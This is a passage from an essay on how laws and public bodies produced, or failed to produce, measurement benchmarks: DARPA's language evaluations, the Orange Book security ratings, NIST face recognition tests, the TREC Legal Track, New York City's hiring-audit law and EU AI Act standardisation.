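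DARPA contributed the money, the referee and the regular deadline, but the idea was older. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. Church and Hestness write that people who worked on document search had promoted shared tasks since the 1960s. Fred Jelinek was also developing the common task framework at IBM in the mid-1980s.

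Machine learning's main conference stayed mostly theoretical until much later than the language conferences did. This rough comparison fits the view that DARPA's programme made the difference in language research. But the language community was also growing fast, and some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees thought it had needed benchmarks because people could no longer judge each other's work through personal contact. They also dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, at least ten years after DARPA's first evaluations. DARPA probably sped up the change and shaped it, but a similar change might have happened without it.

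The tests measured the accuracy of transcription and translation, which was what the sponsor wanted. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for such narrow tasks but object to later ones, such as the image collection ImageNet, that people treat as measures of general ability.

This programme is the clearest success among the American ones, because it changed attention, measurement and practice. In a preview of an article by Liberman and Wayne, Interactive AI Magazine attributes the breakthroughs in language technology to DARPA's quantitative objectives, strong funding over several years and common tasks, and to growing data and computing power. Wayne ran the programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but he and Liberman do not claim that the scores would have been enough without the funding.

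### The Orange Book and its seven classes

The Defense Department wanted secure computers when nobody had a good way to measure security. In the 1960s computers began to serve several people at once, so someone without clearance could be using a machine that held top-secret files. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that expert teams that tried to bypass the security controls of existing systems always succeeded. An Air Force panel estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure systems cost the service $100 million a year.

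At first the government paid contractors to build secure prototypes. In the late 1970s a Defense Department official, Stephen Walker, changed the strategy. The government would publish criteria, computer companies would build commercial products to meet them, and a new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) would rate the products. The criteria became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of their cover. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Schaefer, one of the contributors, dates the first public draft to 24 May 1982 and the orange version to 15 August 1983. NIST (1985) dates the final Defense Department standard to 26 December 1985.

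The fullest account of what followed is by a participant. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the number of evaluations in each class:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (minimal protection) | – |
| C1 | Users control who can see their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also records of users' actions, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
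| B1 | Security labels on data, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the system's specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Proof that it fits, using an approved software tool | 4 |

The figures count evaluations, so a product that was evaluated again in a new version appears more than once. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were in the top three classes, which the centre's staff had expected to be the interesting ones.

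### What a proof of security proved

Class A1 required formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a property. They were attractive because a proof could in principle rule out attacks that nobody had thought of, whereas a failed break-in shows only that those particular attackers failed.

To prove that a system is secure, one first has to define security. The standard definition came from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at the research organisation MITRE in the 1970s. In simplified form it has two rules. If *L* is the secrecy level, *s* a user or program, *r* any file it is reading and *w* any file it is writing to, then

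$$L(r) \le L(s) \quad \text{and} \quad L(r) \le L(w)$$

The first rule prevents a user with secret clearance from reading a top-secret file. The second prevents a program that is reading a secret file from writing to an unclassified one. Without the second rule, an enemy could hide instructions in a harmless-looking program, wait for someone with clearance to run it, and collect the copied secrets from a file anyone could open.

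Real systems did not fit these rules well. A program that manages a shared printer has to read documents at every level and send each to the right queue, which breaks the second rule. Designers had to exempt such programs and show separately that they would not mix up the documents. Secrets could also leak without any forbidden reading or writing. Many systems stop people from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A hidden program with top-secret access could open a shared file to signal 1 and leave it closed to signal 0, and an accomplice without clearance could read the signal by repeatedly trying to change the file. Designers could make such channels slower but found it impractical to remove them all.

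A proof that a system satisfied the two rules covered only its design. In 1979 Grace Nibaldi of MITRE had proposed that the highest classes also require proof of the program code, but this took far too much work. With Gypsy, one of the leading tools, a specialist could verify between two and six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At four lines a day, one specialist would have needed about ten years to verify the 10,000-line security kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first product to reach A1.

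The resulting compromise divided researchers. Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built a well-known theorem prover, called it a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a program with a proven design could still contain any number of errors. Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute, thought it sensible. He argued that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, the manufacturer would be selling a version three or four releases newer, and that finding design flaws early was more useful.

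### Did the criteria help verification research?

Government agencies had funded verification for years before the Orange Book. SRI started work on a provably secure operating system in 1973 and wrote a 400-page specification, but by 1980 its researchers would call the system only "potentially secure". A team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) verified between 35% and 40% of a smaller system and did not finish. Government interest in security increased attention to formal methods, but the Orange Book came out of this research and so could not have started it.

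Its effect on later work was mixed. The security centre approved three sets of verification tools for A1, and MacKenzie and Pottinger say security agencies' support was important in developing them. But the toolmakers had to convert them to run on Multics, the centre's shared mainframe system, just as other users were moving to stand-alone machines. The tools then came under export controls. Walker, who had made verification his main technical priority, complained that the NSA was using up everyone's energy on conversions and then restricting who could see the results.

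Engineers did learn from the attempt. At the System Development Corporation, the first proof teams worked apart from the programmers. The programmers finished first, so the proof teams wrote the specification from the finished code, when the code should have followed the specification. On Blacker, a later network security system, the company trained the two groups in each other's methods and had the proof team check the programmers' work. Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after seven years of development and evaluation. Yet MacKenzie and Pottinger found that design proof was no more common in practice in the mid-1990s than ten years earlier.

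### Why so few products reached A1

The government said it needed highly secure systems but bought few. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never recovered its costs. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so Honeywell dropped the formal proofs. Officials often put strict security requirements in requests for bids and later waived them. Evaluation took years, and the finished products were expensive and out of date, which gave buyers another reason to avoid them.

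Digital Equipment Corporation went furthest before giving up. It conceived an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981, was testing it with outside users by late 1989, and cancelled it in 1990. Export controls would have made it hard to sell even to NATO allies, and many customers had replaced shared computers with workstations. Lipner, the manager who cancelled it, had also reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, so his history is well informed but partly defends his own judgement. MacKenzie and Pottinger, who are outsiders, describe the market in much the same way.

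The lower classes were also difficult to apply. The draft of May 1982 had illustrated the classes with real and planned systems, but the final text contained no examples to guide evaluators. The draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. Vendors and evaluators argued over such questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. In 1988 one evaluator wrote that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. Evaluators also insisted on design documents that the text did not require for C2 or B1, so companies hired people to write them, although their own developers did not use them.

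In 1987 the government lowered its target and told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies had completed 20 evaluations by the end of 1990 and another 56 by 1998. Most major vendors put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, and the features it required, such as control over who can open a file, are common today. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway.

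The American scheme accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own, and companies had to pass two evaluations to sell on both sides of the Atlantic. The international Common Criteria replaced both sets of rules in 1999. By then, independent experts looking for flaws in commercial software had shown that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the US body that runs the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost and limited them to tests of specific features.

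The Orange Book's ratings were therefore a poor measure of what the rule required. Buyers wanted to know whether an intruder could get into a product, but a rating showed only that the product had certain features and documents and, at the highest level, that its design followed a particular model.

Lipner concludes that the criteria sent much of the security research community into "blind alleys", among them formal models of mandatory access rules. This is not evidence against formal methods in general. MacKenzie and Pottinger already saw leadership passing to people working on safety-critical software, such as aircraft controls, where Europe played a larger part and the Orange Book did not apply. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes a revival of the techniques after decades of neglect, and CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, credits a later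 DARPA programme with showing that they could secure military systems. The government's mistake was probably to write one definition of security into its purchasing rules before anyone had tried it widely in practice.

### Face recognition before and after the PATRIOT Act

Face recognition researchers had a common test well before Congress took an interest. Until the early 1990s, most tested their programs on their own pictures, so nobody could compare the results. The Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), which began in 1993, gave them a shared database and ran tests in 1994, 1995 and 1996. The Army Research Laboratory collected 14,051 images of about 1,200 people for DARPA (NIST, 2002). By 2000 companies were selling the technology, and five of them took part in new tests, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2000* (2010) describes as modelled on FERET.

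The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and a 2002 border security law together required NIST to develop and certify accuracy standards for the technology that would check visa holders' identities. In response, NIST and other agencies ran the Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002. Ten companies took part, and the test used 121,589 images of 37,437 people, according to NIST.

The main result concerned verification, in which a system checks whether a person is who they claim to be. The system scores how similar two photographs are and accepts the pair if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold admits fewer impostors but turns away more honest travellers. NIST therefore compared the systems with each one's threshold set to wrongly accept 1% of impostors. At that setting, the best systems rejected 20% of genuine matches in 2000 and 10% in 2002, which is the 50% reduction in errors that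 NIST announced.

The law can hardly have caused this improvement. NIST reported the 90% figure to Congress in November 2002, about a year after the PATRIOT Act, and companies had been working on their products throughout the two years since the previous test. They already had commercial reasons to do so.

Congress did make the test larger and more realistic. The largest earlier face recognition test had used about 1,200 people. For the 2002 test, the State Department supplied photographs from real visa applications, which closely matched the intended use. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002* reports 15 billion comparisons in the largest part of the test, against about 192 million in 2000.

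Iris recognition was a candidate for the same border checks, and NIST considered it promising. But NIST left it out because the agency had decided to certify a technology only if it could test it on images of at least 100,000 people, and no iris collection was nearly that large. Congress had given face recognition the same opportunity, and a government department had millions of suitable face pictures.

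The results also affected the advice Congress received. In a search through 10,000 people, the best face recognition system ranked the right person first 77% of the time, compared with 90% for a single fingerprint. Outdoors, the best system verified only 47% of faces. NIST recommended using two fingerprints and a face image together, and said that face recognition was not suitable for large-scale identification.

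### From two demographic factors to a standing programme

The 2002 test was the first in the series to examine demographic factors. It found that systems recognised men more easily than women, and older people more easily than younger ones. NIST's summary of what the two laws required does not mention such differences. The agency seems to have added the question itself, which took relatively little extra work once it had a large enough collection of pictures. The test did not compare people of different ethnic or national origin, and the State Department's pictures would have been a poor basis for doing so because they all came from consular offices in Mexico.

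NIST returned to the subject in 2019 with a report on demographic effects. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST's overview of the series, the report covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers. The agency tested them on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. Companies that had never checked how their products performed for different demographic groups could now see those results and compare them with their competitors'.

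By then the series had become an ongoing programme. Since the 2006 round, NIST has used images that developers have not seen, so they cannot train their systems on the test images. Developers can now submit an algorithm for verification whenever it is ready. NIST has also added tests of image quality and of whether software can detect a picture that blends two people's faces.

Such a programme can start measuring something new quickly, as the pandemic showed. In 2020 NIST drew artificial masks on photographs it already had and measured how much they reduced accuracy. Its second report, in November, covered 152 algorithms, including 65 that developers had submitted since mid-March. NIST didn't need a new law to do this, because the images, scoring method and competing developers were already in place.

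### A public body and a quantity to score

In each of these programmes, a public body controlled something that engineers wanted. DARPA had grants and common datasets, and NIST had photographs that no company could easily collect. The Defense Department had contracts, but they were worth less than the department assumed in its criteria. Lipner argues that the Orange Book failed because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

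The programmes also differed in whether they could measure small improvements. Every recording had a transcript and every visa photograph belonged to a known person, so evaluators could count mistakes, and a team that made slightly fewer got a slightly better result. The Orange Book gave no partial credit to a company that had done most of the work for A1, and it had no percentage score for security that a researcher could raise by a point. Several researchers argued that their models of security were better than Bell and LaPadula's, but the criteria gave them no common measure on which to show it.

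COMPL-AI's tests for privacy and copyright under the EU AI Act mainly lacked suitable data, much like tests of iris recognition in 2002. An authority that could obtain this data from developers might supply it for testing, as the State Department did for face recognition.

Explainability, the subject of a later DARPA programme, looks more like computer security did in 1983. An official definition could lead researchers to work for years on explanations that satisfy an inspector but do not help a rejected job applicant.

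## What happened when a rule demanded results but left the measuring to others?

NIST ran the tests in DARPA's language programmes and in face recognition, but most laws don't appoint anyone to run tests. A legislature or court demands a result, such as a thorough search or fair hiring, and leaves others to work out how to check it. In US lawsuits, this led to a good public benchmark. In hiring, computer scientists and auditors borrowed a ratio from a 1978 rule of thumb. New York City later made that ratio the core of a compulsory audit, but few employers published their audits.

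### The duty to search 20 million emails

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a stage called discovery. Lawyers usually ask for "any and all" documents on a subject. The other side must search reasonably and in good faith, but the court rules don't require a perfect search.

In 1999 the Justice Department sued several tobacco companies for racketeering. The companies' request for documents ran to 1,726 paragraphs, and the last one extended all the others to the National Archives, which keeps White House records. *The TREC Legal Track* (2007), by Jason Baron, who was the Archives' director of litigation, reports that the Archives ran keyword searches on 20 million White House emails in 2002 and 2003, and that 25 archivists and lawyers read the matches, about 1% of the total. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and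 colleagues, 2010) gives a total of 32 million emails, of which the government searched 18 million. Reading the 200,000 matches took six months.

Baron came to doubt that simple keywords were good enough for so large a collection, but found little research on which methods worked better for lawyers. In the main study, from 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked experienced searchers to find the relevant items among 40,000 documents about a railway accident. The searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only about 20%.

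In late 2004 Baron approached Ellen Voorhees, who managed TREC, a series of text-search contests that NIST ran under the common task framework. Baron and Douglas Oard, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a contest on legal searches, and the TREC Legal Track began in 2006.

Amended federal court rules, which added "electronically stored information" as a legal term, took effect on 1 December 2006, two weeks after that year's TREC conference ended. Lawyers may have expected the amendment, but Baron traces the project to the tobacco case. The need for it came from the much older duty to produce evidence.

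### How the Legal Track tested a search

The organisers needed a large collection of business records that anyone could use, so the track used 6.9 million of the documents that tobacco companies had released under a 1998 settlement with US states. Volunteers from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, invented five legal complaints and wrote 43 document requests for them. In one complaint, a fictional tobacco company had made improper campaign contributions.

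For each request, two lawyers played opposing sides and negotiated a Boolean query, which combines search words with operators such as AND and OR. One request asked for documents about product logos at events in California. The "defence" proposed searching for documents containing "product placement", "logos" and "California". The other side added alternatives such as advertising, marketing, symbols and mascots, and abbreviations of California. The agreed query served as the baseline.

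Six institutions then ran their own software and returned up to 5,000 documents per request. A research assistant who knew the collection well searched it interactively and added up to 100 more. Nobody could read seven million documents for every request, so the organisers pooled about 800 of the results for each one. Over about six weeks, 35 volunteers, including lawyers and law students, judged 32,738 documents.

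Two measures describe how well a search did:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all documents found}}$$

Suppose a collection holds 400 relevant documents, and a search returns 100 documents, 80 of them relevant. Precision is 80%, but recall is 20%. Most of what the lawyer reads is relevant, so the search seems to have gone well, which may be why Blair and Maron's searchers were so confident.

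On average, the negotiated queries found 57% of the known relevant documents. The research assistant found another 11%, and the remaining 32% appeared only in the other systems' results. In NIST's *Proceedings* (2006), Stephen Tomlinson, who took part for the software company Hummingbird, reports that the queries matched less than half of the relevant items on average. Yet no automated system did better overall than the Boolean baseline. The software and the queries each found documents that the other missed.

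### Better estimates and an agreed right answer

The 57% figure was probably too high, because it counted only relevant documents that had reached the pool. In 2007 the organisers let teams return many more documents and estimated the number of relevant ones from samples. To simplify, if volunteers check 500 documents at random out of 100,000 and find ten relevant, the 100,000 probably contain about 2,000. The organisers had written narrow requests in 2006 and 2007, hoping that each would have only a few hundred relevant documents, but the average estimated from the 2007 samples was about 17,000. On that year's requests, the negotiated queries found 22% of the relevant documents in the pool, close to Blair and Maron's figure.

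Sampling had a weakness too, because volunteers' mistakes could inflate the estimated number of relevant documents. If volunteers wrongly marked one in 500 irrelevant documents as relevant, the estimate for a collection of seven million would include about 14,000 irrelevant documents. Oard and colleagues concluded that their method could not reliably measure recall for requests with very few relevant documents.

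The volunteers also disagreed about what was relevant. When the organisers had two people judge the same documents in 2006, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In 2008 the organisers added a task in which a senior lawyer had the final say on each request. Teams could question this lawyer for up to ten hours and appeal against the volunteers' judgements. They won 762 of their 966 appeals.

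Four teams attempted the same request that year, and all four had precision above 70%. The team that spent eight hours with the lawyer had a recall of 62%, while the other three were below 20%. Four teams are too few to prove that the consultation made the difference. Still, the organisers had found a practical way to score a matter of opinion by giving one qualified person the authority to settle it and letting the competitors challenge mistakes.

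Oard and colleagues called the track a "humbling experience" for researchers who had expected modern search methods to win easily. Most teams did not beat the negotiated queries on recall until 2008. By 2009, eight of the 11 teams in the task with a senior lawyer were commercial. The test documents by then included 569,034 emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The track ran every year until 2011, but in 2012 the organisers could not prepare new requests and answers in time. TREC lists 19 publications outside its own proceedings that used the test collections.

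### How the results reached the courts

In 2004 a federal court praised the "glory" of electronic information, which a computer can search in seconds. By 2008 judges had begun to question how lawyers searched it. That year John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington, wrote that lawyers and judges who gave opinions on the choice of search terms would "go where angels fear to tread", and asked for expert evidence. Paul Grimm, a magistrate judge in Maryland, held the same year that a company had lost its right to keep 165 documents confidential because it could not show that it had screened them with a sound keyword search. Rulings like these gave lawyers a financial reason to want evidence about search methods.

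One alternative to keywords was machine-assisted review, in which lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant and software learns from these examples to classify the rest. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used the track's 2009 data to compare this with having people read every document. They chose two teams, from the search company H5 and the University of Waterloo, which had completed five requests between them. The teams had read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the 836,165 emails and attachments, and averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision. Grossman and Cormack concluded that TREC's human reviewers would have done worse even if they had read the whole collection.

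The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry, and results from only two of the 11 teams cannot establish how well a typical product performs. The answer key consisted of the reviewers' own judgements, except where a team had successfully appealed, so the reviewers were marked wrong only where a competing team had challenged them. The study is good evidence that careful machine-assisted review can work, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than reading everything.

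A court first approved machine-assisted review in February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. The employer estimated that reviewing and producing each document would cost $5, or around $15 million for all of them. Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, relied on Grossman and Cormack's study and had commented on a draft of it. He wrote that the Legal Track had replicated Blair and Maron's 20% figure.

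The parties had agreed to use the method and were arguing about the details, so Peck did not have to impose it. The employer wanted to stop after the 40,000 documents that the software ranked highest. Peck refused to set a limit until statistics showed how many relevant documents it would leave out. The employer agreed to check a random sample of 2,399 documents that the software had rejected, and to show the other side everything it used to train and check the software, except privileged material.

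Neither Peck nor the court rules set a minimum recall. Peck used recall and precision to define a good search, but let the acceptable level depend on the cost and importance of each case. With NIST's help, a legal duty that specified no test had led to more research, better measurement and a change in practice.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 US federal agencies issued guidelines on how employers select staff, which included a simple numerical test for possible discrimination. The test compares the selection rate, the share of applicants who get through, across groups defined by race, sex or ethnicity. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact.

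*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 men and 100 women. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, just enough to pass. If only 39 women advanced, the ratio would be 0.78.

Computer scientists could use this ratio almost unchanged. In a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, a "yes" takes the place of a job offer:

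$$\text{impact ratio}(g) = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)}{\max_h P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=h)}$$

Here *Ŷ* = 1 means that the program selects the person, *G* is the person's group, and the denominator is the selection rate of the most favoured group. Researchers often call this ratio "disparate impact", after the legal concept. They can compute it from a program's outputs without knowing how the program works or which applicants were qualified. A developer can also train the program to keep every group's ratio above 0.8, with some loss of accuracy.

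The guidelines were decades old by the time machine learning researchers took much interest in fairness, so they are very unlikely to have started that research. But they offered an easily computed score with a threshold that lawyers recognised. Gerchick and colleagues say the rule has widely shaped standards for auditing hiring software.

### Why passing the ratio does not settle the matter

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but a high ratio does not clear the employer.

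The ratio ignores the number of applicants. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the women's ratio is 0.6, but changing two decisions would have made the numbers equal, and chance could easily explain the gap. If a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.82 passes, even though a difference of 900 people is far too large to be due to chance.

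Whether an employer has broken the law also depends on things the ratio doesn't measure. An employer can defend a selection method that disadvantages a group by showing that the job requires it. An applicant rejected because of her sex has a claim even if the employer hired plenty of other women. Developers who try to raise the ratio can even create a new legal problem. The simplest way to raise it is to give the lower-scoring group an easier pass mark, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

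The 1978 guidelines cover only some kinds of discrimination. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned software that rejected all older applicants, which a table of ratios by race and sex might not have revealed.

### What New York City required

New York City put the ratio into a law on hiring software, Local Law 144, which was enacted in late 2021 and applied from July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must pay an independent auditor to examine them every year. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

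The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied. The law's supporters expected publicity to make hiring fairer, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results and vendors would compete to supply fairer tools.

Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone, so the city adapted the ratio for them. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do so, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top ten, and eight of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 2/8 = 0.25, but the official ratio is still 1.

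The law is also easy to avoid. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the tool's score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one might need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

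In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked a few months after it took effect. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. They searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
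|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The others had not necessarily broken the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't look. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the study could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

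The published ratios looked very good, with only nine of 386 below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a related study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Those clients had a reason not to publish, because a ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination lawsuit against an employer. Such a lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year.

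### What the published audits measured

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting audits and had found 116, in 44 reports, by November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if just one of them is below 0.8, so this figure contradicts the earlier one less sharply than it seems to.

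Many of the numbers meant little. Employers without enough data of their own may use an audit based on data pooled from several employers, so the results may reveal almost nothing about the employer that publishes them. Auditors may also use test data when real data are scarce. In one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real people.

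Missing information caused more widespread trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

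$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose 20 applicants of unknown sex are added to the 100 women of whom 40 advanced. If all 20 were women whom the tool selected, the women's rate rises to 60/120, or 0.5, and their ratio to 1. If all 20 were women whom it rejected, the rate falls to 40/120, or 0.33, and the ratio to 0.67. Under this second, extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share was still 28%.

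Vendors advertised the results despite these problems. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

Enforcement did little to correct this. The city department in charge relies on complaints, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action it had taken. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its checks on employers inaccurate.

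Local Law 144 created work for auditors and gave researchers documents to criticise. But the audits use a ratio that already existed, and nobody can tell from them whether hiring in New York has become fairer.

### Who can challenge the result?

In a lawsuit, the side that asked for documents suffers if the search misses something, so it has good reason to challenge a poor method, and a judge can make the other side defend its method. The searching side can't exempt itself, and it wants a cheap method that will withstand a challenge. Both sides and the judge therefore had a use for reliable figures on recall.

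A job applicant in New York is in a much weaker position. She may never learn that software scored her application, she cannot see the data behind the audit, and Local Law 144 gives her no right to sue. The employer decides whether the law applies and gains nothing by publishing a bad result.

Even in lawsuits, a strong incentive was not enough to produce a public test. Blair and Maron showed in 1985 that lawyers' searches missed most of the evidence, but nobody set one up for another two decades. That test, the Legal Track, depended on documents that earlier legal proceedings had made public, on hundreds of volunteers, and on an official who thought of asking NIST.

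The four-fifths ratio suits an agency deciding which employers to investigate first, because a mistake at that stage only wastes some time. It is a poor basis for declaring a program fair. But the ratio is convenient, and officials and lawyers already recognise it, so an auditor who can report 0.85 to a client may see little reason to develop a better measure.

If the standards bodies don't supply a test of explainability for the EU AI Act, the situation will resemble hiring in New York more than a lawsuit, because a rejected applicant can seldom tell whether the explanation she receives is true. Firms would have more reason to pay for good tests if she could challenge the explanation and the employer then had to show that it described how the software reached its result.

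## What means does the EU have to turn the Act into tests?

By early December 2026, the AI Office was enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, but legislators had postponed the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

### A duty to encourage benchmarks

Article 15(2) comes closest to ordering a benchmark. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" to address how to measure accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" in high-risk systems. It must do this with bodies such as metrology authorities, which specialise in measurement. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that it should also work with international partners.

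Article 15(2) sets no deadline or budget, so the Commission might satisfy it by holding a few conferences. The US Congress gave NIST much firmer orders for border checks. A test of explanations might count as a "relevant performance metric", but Article 15(2) doesn't oblige the Commission to treat it as one.

Even this duty does not apply yet. The *Article 15* page in the online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date for the whole article. The Commission is free to start sooner, and the Joint Research Centre already studies benchmarking methods. Some researchers have started too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the article's legal terms in light of machine learning research, partly to inform the benchmarks that Article 15(2) mentions.

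The next paragraph of Article 15 may have more practical effect. It requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Buyers of CV-sorting software could then compare products, but only if the providers used the same metric. Suppose ten of 100 applicants are suitable. A program that rejects everyone is correct in 90 cases, so its provider could declare an accuracy of 90% even though the program found no suitable applicants. A standard could prevent this by specifying the metric.

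### The first standard is about management

The Commission first asked for standards in 2023. Under its later request, following a standard can give a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which set the technical requirements for high-risk systems, including robustness and human oversight. The newsletter adamleonsmith predicted that the standards organisations would probably not adopt any before 2026. It blamed the number and complexity of the standards, the need to reach agreement in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered. The last problem is the most serious for measurement, because a committee can adapt an existing text on record keeping but has nothing to adapt when no test exists.

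In October 2025 the standards organisations shortened their procedure. A draft normally goes to national members for comment, in a stage called the enquiry, and then to a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passed the enquiry could skip the vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The organisations called the change exceptional and temporary.

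The first result was EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then has to check that a standard reflects the law before the standard gains legal effect. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October.

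The standard EN 18286 changes very little for measurement, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". It covers a company's governance, documentation and control over a system throughout its life, which Article 17 of the Act requires. An auditor could use it to check that the maker of CV-sorting software has and follows a procedure for testing it, but would need another source for what to test and what result is good enough. When CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286, it described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come.

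### If the standards do not arrive

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that don't meet the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of compliance as following a standard. A provider that prefers another method has to show that the method is at least as good.

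Common specifications could therefore put a particular test into EU law without an industry committee's agreement. But the Commission would have no better choice of tests than the committee had. For a property that researchers cannot yet score, the Commission too would probably have to prescribe documents and procedures.

The Commission can also issue guidelines, a milder option. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case the standards are not ready by the 2027 deadline. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, but following them does not create a presumption of compliance. They are quicker to write than a common specification, but a firm would have less reason to pay for a test that appeared only in a guideline.

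Manufacturers of some regulated products have a financial interest in seeing the standards finished soon, but no particular reason to want demanding ones. Product law sometimes lets them certify their own goods if they follow harmonised standards. When such a product contains high-risk AI, they keep this option only if they have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's technical requirements. Otherwise they must pay an outside body to assess the product.

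### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

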